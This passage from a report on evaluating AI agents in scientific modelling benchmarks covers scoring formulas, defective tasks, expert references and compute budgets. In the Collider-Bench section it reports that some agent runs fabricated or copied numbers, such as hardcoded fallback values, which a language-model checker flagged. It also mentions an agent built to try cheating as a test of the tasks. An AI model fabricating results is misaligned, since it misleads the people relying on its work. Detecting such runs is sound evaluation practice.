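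Gates are especially useful for design problems, which rarely have one right answer. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software. When the task is to optimise a design, for instance by making a part lighter, the design must satisfy every engineering constraint before it receives a quality score between 0 and 1. This stops an agent from gaining marks for a very light part that would break, but it also gives a design that narrowly misses one constraint the same zero as an empty file.

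### Reproducing a published analysis

Physicists outside the experimental teams at CERN often want to reuse a published search for new particles to test their own theories. They have to rebuild the analysis from the paper with public software, which only approximates what the teams use internally. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) turns this work into ten tasks based on four papers. The agent simulates collisions that produce a hypothetical particle, simulates the detector's response, and applies the paper's rules for selecting events. It then predicts how many events fall into each bin of a histogram. It has two and a half hours and 128 processor cores.

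The grader measures the distance between the predicted counts ŷ and the reference counts y:

d = √[Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σy²]

A perfect match gives 0, and a run passes if d is below 0.33. The predicted count in bin k is roughly

ŷ_k = L × σ × β × a_k

where L is the size of the dataset, σ the rate at which collisions produce the particle, β the share of particles that decay in the relevant way, and a_k the fraction of simulated events that survive the selection and land in the bin. The first three factors multiply every bin equally. An agent that gets everything right except for a σ that is 40% too high will produce a histogram of exactly the right shape, and fail with d = 0.4. Agents did in fact reproduce the shape much better than the total count, and several of them mishandled the tool that computes σ. A pass rate alone would not reveal how close such an agent had come, so Faroughy and colleagues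 report the two kinds of error separately.

Because the papers omit details, even an expert has to guess at some choices, and the tolerance must allow for that. A physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7 first solved every task, and the worst error in this supervised work became the threshold of 0.33. Faroughy and colleagues call this lenient, because an agent only has to match the weakest supervised result. But the supervised work included comparing the counts with the published ones and judging where any discrepancy came from, whereas the agents did not see the published counts. The threshold therefore shows how close the public tools can get when the published counts are available, and a specialist without them might do worse. None of the six agents, of which Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the strongest, reliably matched the supervised results, and this difference in information may explain part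 of the gap.

Another weakness of reproduction tasks is that the answer may already be public. Faroughy and colleagues forbid agents to copy it, and they check for copying by having a language model read the files and logs of each run. The model classified 87% of 364 runs as genuine attempts and 6% as having produced no valid result. In another 6%, the agent had made up the numbers or taken them from elsewhere, for example by writing fallback values into its code. Most of these last runs came from smaller models.

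### Workflows from working scientists

The evaluators choose the work in all these benchmarks. Terminal-Bench-Science asks scientists to submit tasks from their own research. A group led from Stanford University runs it with the team behind Terminal-Bench, a series of tests for agents that work in a command-line terminal. By the first release, in August 2026, scientists had proposed 920 tasks. Reviewers approved 464 for development, contributors submitted 386 finished versions, and 70 made it into the benchmark. The 70 tasks range from astronomy to medicine and include some theorem proving, so only part of the benchmark is scientific modelling. Each task has its own tests, which check the files the agent produces.

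The best agent at release, Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0% of the tasks on average over three runs. The score was low partly because reviewers accepted only tasks that leading systems could not already solve easily. They calibrated the difficulty against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The score therefore does not measure how much of a scientist's computing work an agent could do.

Newer models soon passed the ceiling. Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3% on the leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench-Science*. Both models are from September 2026. In the physical sciences they scored 58.8% and 60.8%, respectively. GPT-6 Astra used less than a third as many tokens as Claude Opus 5 had, so a larger token budget does not explain the rise.

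The score can also depend on who runs the test. The leaderboard gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 40% (±3.4 points), while Anthropic reports 52.6%, according to *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026). For Claude Opus 5, the two sources differ by only one point. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 12.6-point gap for Fable 5.1, so different run settings are a likely cause.

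### Defective tasks and false ceilings

If correct work cannot pass some of a benchmark's tasks, no agent can score 100%. The best score limits how common such tasks can be, assuming the agent did not cheat. In CompMat-Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra failed only two of the 94 fully guided tasks, so at most two can be impossible. In Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra's average of 68.1% means that it solved at least that share of the tasks at least once, so at most 32% can be impossible. When the best score was 30%, up to 70% could have been impossible. A low ceiling on a new benchmark is therefore hard to interpret, because nobody has yet shown that most of the tasks can be done.

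A common defect is missing information, such as the equations absent from the papers in one of Lamb's translation tasks, and it can be hard to recognise. A task in CompMat-Bench asks for the inputs to a simulation of two stacked crystal layers with six types of atom. One line must name an element for each type, but the agents' manual does not state this rule, and its example has only two types. All four of the closely studied agents wrote two names instead of six, and in repeated runs three models made the same mistake in 15 out of 15 trials. Zhang and colleagues count this as a gap in the agents' practical knowledge. One could also call the task incomplete, since a person would normally learn the rule from the first error message. To help settle the question, a specialist who has never used this feature could try the task with the same files.

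Lei and colleagues deal with missing information by letting their agent, MarkovSim, ask for it. If a request to compress a cube gives no dimensions or material, MarkovSim asks for them before it builds anything. In the tests, a stronger language model played the engineer, without access to the published answers. It reviewed the work at 134 points and made 27 corrections, all about engineering intent, such as the direction of a load. This is closer to how engineers work, but the score includes the reviewer's help.

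A task is also defective if its tolerance is narrower than the normal differences between solvers' results. With such a tolerance, a sound model of the tapered beam would have failed every time. The tolerance needed depends on where the agent starts. In CompMat-Bench's analysis tasks, every agent receives the same simulation output, so the tolerance only has to cover differences in the analysis. In the workflows, it must also cover differences between simulations.

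The risk of rejecting a correct answer also grows with the number of checks. If each check wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers, independently of the others, a task with 12 checks (the median in CompMat-Bench) would reject 11% of them, and one with 55 checks (the maximum) would reject 42%. The real rate must be much lower, given that one model passed 92 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* describes how the developers of an earlier, mostly software-based test made a related repair by removing tasks that had arbitrary thresholds or that nobody could reproduce.

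Graders can also reject valid alternative solutions. Zhang and colleagues found and corrected several such cases while analysing failed runs, but warn that others may remain. Analysing failed runs cannot reveal the opposite mistake, where a grader passes bad work and so makes the ceiling too high. Gao and colleagues check for both mistakes by running each grader on the reference solution, other valid solutions and deliberately flawed ones.

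Zhang and colleagues also have a specialist review each task before use. The reviewer checks whether the files give away the answer, the prompt is clear, the reference is physically reasonable, and a correct answer could fail. Terminal-Bench-Science adds trial runs to its human reviews. According to Snorkel AI, these include a run of a known solution, runs by leading agents, and a run by an agent that tries to cheat. Running the known solution can prove that the task is passable, but not that the instructions are sufficient, because the solution's author already knew what the grader wanted. The organisers plan to retire tasks that turn out to be underspecified in use, and they keep versions of every task so that they can regrade old runs after a correction.

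## Where the expert score comes from

Lamb's best agent formula timed the onset of rain with 29% less error than the published Seifert–Beheng scheme, but only 8% less than the retuned one. Both schemes are expert work, so the agent beat the experts either way. Other benchmarks take their expert score from a solution written for the benchmark or from people who attempt the task, and each kind of reference supports a different claim about the agent.

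### Published methods, as printed, rerun or retuned

The reference that takes the least effort to obtain is a number printed in a paper. *NatureBench* uses one for each of its 90 tasks and computes a relative gap,

g = ± (m − m_pub) / |m_pub|

where m is the agent's score and m_pub the paper's. The sign is positive for measures where higher is better and negative for errors. The agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is above 0.1.

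How hard it is to surpass a paper therefore depends on how the paper expressed its result. If a paper reports 95% accuracy, a perfect agent reaches only g = 0.05 and cannot surpass it. If the paper reports the same result as a 5% error rate, an agent that cuts the rate to 4% has g = 0.2 and easily surpasses it. On any measure where higher is better and the maximum is 1, no agent can surpass a published value above about 0.91. This may partly explain why the strongest agent matched far more papers than it surpassed.

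Averages of relative gains can also be misleading. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports how far four agents improved on the baselines of 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average gain, 10.4%, but most of it came from three benchmarks, where it gained 64.4%, 46.4% and 14.7%. Its average on the other 17 was just under 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower average, 9.6%, but was the best of the four agents on nine benchmarks, while Opus was the best on six.

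An agent that beats a published score shows that a better result on that test is possible, but not that it is a better scientist than the researchers who published the score. They had to come up with the method, often with no earlier score to aim at, and may have stopped improving it once it supported their scientific point. They may also have used different hardware or slightly different data.

Rerunning the method under the benchmark's conditions removes that last difference. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), which introduces the benchmark STEMBench, reproduces published methods to get its expert references. In computer science, *FrontierCS 2* (2026) grades most of its tasks against code that the papers' authors released. Using the authors' code is safer, because a poor reproduction, like Lamb's copy of SuperdropNet, lowers the standard.

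Retuning the published method, as Lamb did with the rain schemes, goes a step further. If an agent still beats the retuned method, its advantage probably comes from more than better coefficients.

### Commissioned solutions, live participants and groups

Some evaluators have specialists write a solution for the benchmark, as Xu and colleagues did for AutoLab. Unlike most published methods, such a solution addresses exactly the task and measure given to the agent. Its score depends heavily on how long the specialist worked. In a drug-discovery test described in Deep Origin's *when last year became ancient history*, experts' solutions scored 33.6% under a ten-hour limit and 77.8% without one. An agent that scored 50% would be well ahead of the first result and far behind the second. Such an expert score therefore shows what a certain kind of specialist produced in a certain time, and it means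 little if the evaluators report neither the kind of specialist nor the time.

Live participants give a more direct comparison, because evaluators can set people and agents the same task and deadline. Programming contests already work this way. Sakana AI entered an agent in a four-hour optimisation programming contest. The agent came first against 804 human participants and also beat the solution that the organisers had intended. If that solution had been the only reference, evaluators would not have known how many contestants could also beat it.

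When several experts take part, evaluators must also choose which one to compare the agent with. The larger the group, the harder it is to beat its best member, so a claim that an agent beat the best human means little without the number of humans. Suppose an agent is exactly as good as a person picked at random from the same population. It has one chance in six of beating the best of five people and one in 58 of beating the best of 57, but about an even chance of beating the median of either group.

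A fixed rank has a similar problem. MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions, awards agents medals according to where they would have placed among the human entrants. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports that its agent system won a medal in 70.2% of the competitions. The share of entrants who earn a medal falls from 40% in a small competition to 10% in a very large one, so the same medal rate can reflect quite different standings, depending on the mix of competitions.

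### Scores rescaled between two anchors

One task may measure error in minutes and another in electronvolts, so evaluators rescale the scores before averaging them. The usual formula is

normalised score = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the top and the bottom both change sign.

Lamb's study does not use such a score, but its onset errors can illustrate one. The errors are 5.5 minutes for the best agent formula, 7.7 for the published scheme and 6.0 for the retuned one. If a simple baseline had an error of 12 minutes, the best agent formula would score (5.5 − 12) / (7.7 − 12) = 1.51 against the published scheme and (5.5 − 12) / (6.0 − 12) = 1.08 against the retuned one. The same formula appears to be far ahead of the experts in the first comparison and nearly tied with them in the second. The score also depends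 on the baseline, as the next table shows for three assumed values.

| Assumed baseline error (minutes) | Score against the published scheme | Score against the retuned scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.33 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 1.04 |

A weak baseline pushes the normalised score of every good solution towards 1, because the agent and the expert both improve on it so much that the difference between them is small in comparison. A baseline close to the reference exaggerates that difference, and can make a lead of two minutes look like an eightfold advantage. A normalised score of 1.5 therefore means that the agent improved on the evaluators' chosen baseline by one and a half times as much as the expert did, not that its work is 50% better.

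Averaging can also hide tasks on which an agent falls short of the expert. An agent that scores 0.2 on one task and 1.8 on another averages 1.0, which looks like expert performance, although it reached the expert's level on only one task. Evaluators can prevent this by capping each score at 1, but then the average no longer shows how far an agent has exceeded the expert's score.

The two anchors also determine what a unit of progress measures. STEMBench takes its baseline from a submission that uses no knowledge of the field, so that the gap between it and the expert reference represents scientific insight. This works only if engineering cannot close the gap, and in the rain study, retuning alone closed most of it. STEMBench does report the raw score beside both anchors, so readers can redo the calculation with a reference they consider fairer.

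### Anchoring the scale to the best attainable result

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets its upper anchor, 100%, at an estimate of the best result that current technology allows, rather than at a person's work. Its 26 long engineering tasks include seven in scientific computing, such as relocating a sequence of earthquakes or forecasting a storm surge. The formula is the same as before, with the estimated limit in place of the expert reference, and scores cannot go below 0 or above 100%.

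Knowing the limit is difficult. Cole and colleagues know it exactly for six tasks, such as one where the best possible result is solving every chess puzzle. For six others they estimate an engineering bound, such as the highest speed a processor could reach. Four limits add a margin to the best known result. In one of these, the limit is a concrete building that costs 0.37% less than the best known design. Eight limits come from a model or a reference solution, and the task authors simply set the last two as targets. Some of these limits may be impossible to reach, and agents may exceed others.

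Evaluators who create their own data can calculate the highest score achievable. Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, did this for a business data science benchmark. They wrote the process that generates the data, so they could work out the score of someone who knew that process perfectly. Any remaining error is noise that no method can predict. The same method works for scientific tasks with simulated data, although the limit applies to the simulator and may not hold for real measurements.

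SciModelingBench, one of the benchmarks on which Huawei's team tested its system, uses a measure called normalised enrichment, which has a maximum of 100. In drug screening, enrichment is how much richer a shortlist is in good candidates than a random selection. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 compounds work and the agent may pick 100. A random pick would contain one working compound on average, and a perfect pick would contain 100. If random picking counts as 0, an agent that finds 40 scores 100 × (40 − 1) / (100 − 1) = 39, and a specialist who finds 30 scores 29. If the agent were scored relative to the specialist instead, it would get 39/29, or 1.34, which doesn't show that it missed 60 of the 100 working compounds.

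On such a scale, an expert is scored like any other entry, so replacing a weak expert with a strong one doesn't change the agent's score. In the rain example, suppose that no formula could get the onset error below two minutes. With the baseline at 12 minutes, the published scheme scores 43, the retuned scheme 60 and the agent's formula 65. If the limit were four minutes instead, the scores would be 54, 75 and 81. The order stays the same, but the agent's distance from the top score shrinks from 35 points to 19, and nobody knows the true limit for the rain formulas.

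A scale of this kind also can't show how well people would do unless people have taken the test. Claude Fable 5.2 leads OWE-Bench with 54.6%, but Cole and colleagues warn that the scores are not percentages of human capability. A skilled engineer with the same tools and hours might score 30% or 80%. As the closest thing to a human comparison, the task authors ran existing public programs, such as standard software for locating earthquakes, on slightly different versions of some of the tasks. None scored above 0.259 against a ceiling of 1. Since the agents could build on public methods, this mainly shows that the tasks need substantial work beyond those methods.

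### One hundred programs with expert solutions

A test from late 2026 uses commissioned or otherwise task-specific expert solutions on a much larger scale. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026), agents received 100 working scientific programs and had up to 12 hours to improve each one. They could edit or replace the code and use development data, but separate hidden cases decided the final score. An agent won a task if its program scored higher than the expert solution.

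Claude Opus 5.5 won 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol won 81, GLM-5.3 won 67 and Grok 4.7 won 61. Claude won 72 of its 86 by more than five points.

Each agent attempted each task once, under one software setup. When an agent and an expert solution are evenly matched, a single run is close to a coin toss, so a second run could turn some of Claude's 14 narrow wins into losses and some of its 14 failures into wins. The order of the top two models is also uncertain. Claude won five more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol. The evidence that Claude is better would be strongest if it also won every task that GPT-6.1 Sol won, but even then, two equally good models would produce a difference that one-sided about one time in 16. The 25-task gap between Claude and Grok 4.7 is too large for chance to explain, whichever tasks each of them won.

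The expert score is the weakest part of the evidence. EconoTimes does not report who wrote the expert solutions, how long they took or whether they had the same development data. If the experts spent weeks on each program, 86 wins would be striking. If they spent an afternoon, or if the solutions are published methods that nobody tuned to these data, the wins would resemble the agents' wins over the published rain scheme, most of which disappeared after retuning. All four models won well over half of the tasks, which suggests that many expert solutions left obvious room for improvement.

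All four also appear in OWE-Bench, which measures distance to an estimated limit:

| Model | Expert solutions beaten, out of 100 | OWE-Bench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 | 41.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 | 11.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 | 7.0 |

The agents rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them are very different. GLM-5.3 won more than three-quarters as many tasks as Claude in the first test but has less than a third of Claude's score in the second. The choice of tasks must explain part of this, since OWE-Bench covers more than science and left out tasks that leading models already did well. The scoring probably contributes too, because a win counts the same whether the agent barely beat the expert or came close to the best possible program. Once most agents can beat the expert, a count of wins hides the differences between them.

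Claude Opus 5.5's 86 wins are compatible with Anthropic's judgement, in its *System Card* (2026), that the model is still far from substituting for the company's own research scientists and engineers. In the 100-task test, someone else had already chosen the problem, written a working program, collected the data and decided how to measure success. EconoTimes notes that the test leaves out physical experiments, new data collection and work that needs a person to judge it.

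### People who take the same test

Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs delivery vehicles for gene therapy, built a comparison between models and 57 human participants. Anthropic uses it in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Both groups learn from unpublished measurements how biological sequences relate to their function, predict the function of further sequences, and design new ones.

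In many other comparisons, a model has an advantage over people because it may have been trained on the paper behind a published method and on later papers that improve on it. Here the measurements are unpublished, so the model has to learn the relation from the data, as the participants do. General knowledge of biology and machine learning still helps both.

Prediction and design also need separate comparisons. A model that predicts well on sequences similar to the measured ones can be wrong about unusual sequences, and a search for the best design tends to find the sequences whose function the model overestimates. A participant who knows this may choose safer designs and do better than someone with a more accurate model.

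Testing a group of 57 participants gives a distribution of scores instead of a single reference, but it places an agent only roughly among specialists. If an agent outscored 43 of the 57 (75%), and the participants were a random sample of specialists, its true rank could plausibly be anywhere from the 63rd to the 85th percentile. However, participants are rarely a random sample, and no calculation can correct for who agreed to take part.

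The AgentDS competition of Luo and colleagues shows how much the rest of the set-up matters. Its 17 challenges come from business fields such as insurance and retail banking, so it contributes a design and not evidence about science. In October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members competed for ten days. Each challenge ranked the teams that submitted a solution, with a score of

q = (n + 1 − r) / n

where n is the number of teams that submitted and r is the team's rank. The winner gets 1, the last team gets 1/n, and a team that submits nothing gets 0. The final score averages the challenges within each of six fields and then averages the fields.

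Luo and colleagues later placed AI systems in the same ranking. MorphMind, a data-analysis agent, came ninth with a score of 0.510, and the coding agent Claude Code came tenth with 0.458. Both were far above the median team, which scored 0.156. But if every team had entered every challenge, the average team would have scored about 0.52. The low median suggests that most teams skipped many challenges, so an agent could outscore those teams just by attempting all 17. The top eight teams, which beat every AI system, are a better standard.

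Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI outperform either alone, and that human expertise remains essential. Their data give limited support for this. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, less than three hours in total, while the teams had ten days. All the teams could use AI, so no group worked without it. But the agents had a stronger model than the teams could use, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the competition had closed. A fairer test would give agents the full ten days and let the teams use the same model.

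### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people with very different preparation. The specialists who wrote the OWE-Bench tasks had a master's degree or doctorate in their field, at least ten years of experience, or both. Anyone could register for AgentDS. It received more than 400 registrations, but only 80 people were on teams that submitted something. Credentials are also a weak guide to skill at a particular task. A climate scientist who has spent ten years analysing rainfall may never have written a rain formula, and someone with less experience overall who has written several could easily do better.

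Experts also differ in their motives. Contestants compete for a place in the ranking, while a contractor is paid for a finished solution and has little reason to spend another day on the last one per cent. An agent that has to maximise a score may keep making small improvements that no working scientist would bother with. These improvements do raise the benchmark score, but if the agent beats an expert who stopped when the result was good enough, the gap reflects a difference in effort as well as in ability.

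Familiarity with the tools can favour either side. A live participant may spend the first hours learning an unfamiliar simulator or submission system, which matters much more in a four-hour test than in a ten-day one. An agent may know the software's manual but lack the habits people learn from error messages, as in the CompMat-Bench task on stacked crystal layers. Practice tasks for people, and manuals and trial runs for agents, would reduce both problems.

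The meaning of the expert score depends on whether the experts may use AI. A score earned without AI shows what the agent could replace, while a score earned with AI shows what a person adds to an AI system, since a participant with access to the same agent could in principle submit its work unchanged and get about the same result. Both are useful, but allowing AI is closer to how specialists now work, and evaluators may find it hard to recruit people to work without it. The reference for Collider-Bench already comes from a physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7. Such references rise as the models improve, so a steady gap between agents and experts over several years could hide rapid progress by both.

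### Whether a weak reference is better than none

Despite all these faults, evaluators have reason to report a human score alongside the raw agent scores, because even an imperfect one is more informative than none. A reader can't judge an onset error of 5.5 minutes without knowing whether specialists typically achieve 2 minutes or 20. A reference solution also shows that its score is attainable, which matters when every agent scores lower.

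The objection to including an expert score is that readers remember "beat the experts" and forget which experts. A research group that replaces a specialist because of such a headline has been misled by the expert score, and might have made a better decision with no human comparison. The risk is greatest when the expert score is a weak reference and its origin is unstated.

How much a comparison with an expert reference reveals depends on the result and on how strong the reference is. An agent has a clear shortcoming on a task if it loses to a weak reference, such as an untuned formula or a solution written in an afternoon, and has clearly done something valuable if it beats a strong one, such as the best of several specialists with ample time. Beating a weak reference or losing to a strong one is much less informative. Evaluators usually know whether their reference is too weak or too strong,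 and can report this along with the time its author spent, the data and tools available, and any use of AI.

In the 100-task test, this makes the 14 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 did not win the most promising ones to examine. Repeated runs would show which of those results were due to chance. For the rest, a second specialist could try to improve the expert solution. If that proves easy, the agent missed an available improvement, but if it proves very hard, the first expert's program may already have been close to the best possible.

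## What a fixed compute budget holds equal and what it does not

The agents in the 100-task test had up to 12 hours to improve each program. Even if the experts had also worked for exactly 12 hours, only the time would have been equal. An agent can write dozens of versions of a program while a person writes one, but a six-hour simulation takes six hours for both. Budgets that are equal in one resource, such as hours, are usually unequal in another, such as money.

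### Five currencies

Wall-clock time is the easiest limit to apply to people and agents alike. How much it favours the agent depends on how long the simulation runs. Suppose a person needs an hour to plan and code each change, an agent needs five minutes, and testing each change takes one simulation. The table shows how many changes each could test in 48 hours of work.

| Length of one simulation | Person | Agent |
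|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 47 | 480 |
| 1 hour | 24 | 44 |
| 10 hours | 4 | 4 |

The agent gets ten times as many tries as the person when the simulation is fast, but no more when it is slow. Benchmarks that leave out long simulations to save compute therefore also give agents an advantage whenever both have the same deadline.

Processor hours count only the computation, so a participant can think for a week without using any of the budget. This measure suits work in which simulation uses most of the resources. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, have no human equivalent, so a token budget can only make agents equal to one another. Money can cover salaries, model fees and processors in one sum, but the sum changes whenever prices do. Counting simulator calls is simple, but a fine run counts the same as a coarse one, even though it may need hundreds of times as much computation.

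### Counting the simulator's work

Cao and colleagues designed SimulCost to avoid that last problem. For 11 simulators of fluid flow, heat, solids and plasmas, they used the solver's algorithm to derive a formula for the number of main arithmetic operations a run requires. This number is their measure of compute, and it is the same on a laptop as on a cluster. A twelfth simulator, the plasma code EPOCH, is too complex for such a formula, so they timed it on fixed hardware and report it separately.

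In each task, the agent sets one parameter while the others stay at reasonable values. Of the 19 parameters the tasks cover, seven set the grid resolution, two set the time step, five set when an iterative solver may stop, and five are specific to one solver. Combining these with different physical scenarios and three levels of required accuracy gives 2,643 tasks that allow a single guess and 2,304 that allow up to ten tries. After each try, the agent learns whether the solution converged, how far the solution differs from a finer run, and how much computation the agent has used so far.

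The reference is a scan, a plain sweep through about 20 values. For each task the agent solves,

efficiency = cost of the reference / cost of the agent

With a single guess, the reference is the compute used by the least demanding adequate setting the scan found, so an efficiency of 1 is close to a perfect guess. With ten tries, the reference is the compute used by the whole scan, so an efficiency of 1 only matches that mechanical procedure. The table gives the results for five models.

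| | One guess | Up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, low accuracy required | 64% | 73% |
| Average success, high accuracy required | 39% | 71% |
| Computation used when successful | 2 to 6 times the cheapest adequate setting | typically 1.5 to 2.7 times the whole scan |

Ten tries can use more computation than a scan of twenty values because the computation per run rises steeply with resolution. Suppose it grows with the cube of the resolution, and a scan doubles the resolution until the answer is good enough. If the scan takes three runs, they use 1, 8 and 64 units, or 73 in total. An agent that starts at twice the necessary resolution succeeds on its first call, but that call uses 512 units. Counting calls would make the agent look three times as efficient as the scan, although it used seven times as much computation.

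Cao and colleagues saw this kind of caution with familiar parameters such as grid resolution, where the models tended to choose safe values that wasted computation. Starting a search algorithm from a model's guess raised success by 8.6% but doubled the computation. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made no significant difference. Examples from earlier runs improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's guesses, and it saved much more computation when the examples included how much each run had used. But when it had ten tries, the examples made it do worse, because it stayed too close to the values it had seen.

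The success rates are probably out of date, since the models are from 2025 or earlier. The compute ratio partly reflects the protocol, because the models could only exchange text with the simulator. An agent with a terminal could write a short loop and run the scan itself, as Cao and colleagues recommend. No specialist attempted the tasks, so SimulCost does not show whether an experienced person would use less computation than the scan.

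### Budgets at which the ranking reverses

Changing the time limit can change which side wins. The best-known example is *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024), which compared human experts with the agents of that time on AI research engineering. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

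The lead reverses because agents and people make progress at different times. An agent's score climbs early, because it has working code within minutes, and then flattens if the agent keeps adjusting its first idea. A person's score stays low while they read the code and plan, and climbs later. The scores in RE-Bench crossed somewhere between two and eight hours, so an evaluation with a single time limit would have shown a clear win for either agents or people, depending on the limit. The 32-hour result also combines several attempts, so part of the experts' lead may come from keeping the best of them.

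METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, proposes measuring the crossing point as an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than an agent. METR illustrates it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, individual models had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 for the whole human effort. The newest Claude model in that test was Opus 4.8, and later models may have much longer horizons.

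The point at which human experts overtake agents on one kind of work may not apply to another. Much of an agent's early lead comes from writing code quickly, and it would lose most of that lead on work that requires a slow simulator.

### How much computation an agent needs to match an expert

Evaluators can fix the score and compare the budgets needed to reach it, instead of fixing the budget and comparing scores. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal* for eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the reference.

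TasteVal measures how well a participant designs experiments and interprets the results. To remove differences in coding speed, neither the experts nor the tested models write any code. They describe an experiment in words, and the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out on one H100, a processor made for AI work. A run ends after 40 hours of processor activity or 120 hours of wall-clock time, whichever comes first. The main result is the compute multiplier:

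compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed / processor hours the model needed

Both numbers refer to the same score. If an expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. The multiplier is the same kind of ratio as SimulCost's efficiency, with an expert in place of the scan.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but its average normalised score on the same runs was only 1.14. The figures differ because progress slows towards the end of a run, so a model that matches the expert early may gain little in the time left. The 2.3 estimate is also partly indirect. The multiplier does not reflect how far a model exceeds the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and converted the result into expert units.

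The processor limit was the same for everyone, but little else was:

| Per run | Models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on processor time | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Median time taken | 48 hours elapsed | 67 hours worked |
| Average cost | $282 (Opus 5.5) | $9,123 |
| Experiments proposed | 24 (Opus 5.5) | 49 (best attempt per task) |

The experts also had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand, and they were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments.

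If the evaluators had matched spending instead, Opus 5.5 could have made about 32 attempts for the price of one expert's, and the best of them would probably have scored higher. But those attempts could have used up to 1,280 processor hours, compared with the expert's 40. The dollar figures also depend on engineering. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn cut a tested model's fees to about a fifth by storing and reusing text it had already processed, without changing its performance.

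The relative difference in cost would shrink if the computation were more expensive. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, 40 processor hours cost $100. If a climate or plasma simulation cost $20,000, an expert's run would cost only about 1.4 times as much as the agent's. Reaching the same score with less than half the computation would then save more money than replacing the expert's labour. No result from AI research shows that agents would achieve this saving with a climate model, but evaluators could measure it in the same way.

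The size of the budget made little difference to the outcome. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every limit of 10 hours or more. There was no crossing like the one in RE-Bench. On the four tasks where they plotted score against money, Opus 5.5 did better than the human experts at lower cost throughout, so it had no expenditure horizon within the tested range.

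However, cutting off a long run is not quite the same as setting a short limit. The strongest human participants used their first experiment to measure how much results vary by chance, which helps most in a long run. If they had known they had only ten hours, they might have skipped this step and scored higher by the tenth hour.

Under a processor limit, an agent can also use more tokens to save computation. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which raised the total cost by 53%. The computation it needed for the same score appeared to fall by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so the gain may be due to chance.

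### Larger token budgets and more submissions

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied the token budget directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. None of the five main benchmarks is about scientific modelling, but they cover several kinds of work. The table gives the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are in points on its own scale or in runs above a median score.

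| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from more tokens | Gain from more submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
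| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two small gains in software and command-line work were measured from starting budgets that were already large. TerminalBench's budget grew by less than half, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. On HealthBench, by contrast, more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems.

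The gains from more submissions were measured by counting a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. In the other runs, counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most of the benchmarks. A scientist who has to choose one of an agent's answers without knowing which is correct would see a smaller gain.

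An agent's success rate also depends on how its token budget is divided. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens, again counting any correct answer as a success. Splitting the budget raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it raised the rate only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models did worse. Modelling work in which each step builds on earlier ones may well resemble FrontierMath more than Humanity's Last Exam.

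A low budget can also hide progress between generations of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. In its trends report, the UK's AI Security Institute, where most of the study's researchers work, treats a score that is still rising when the evaluation stops as a lower bound on what the model can do.

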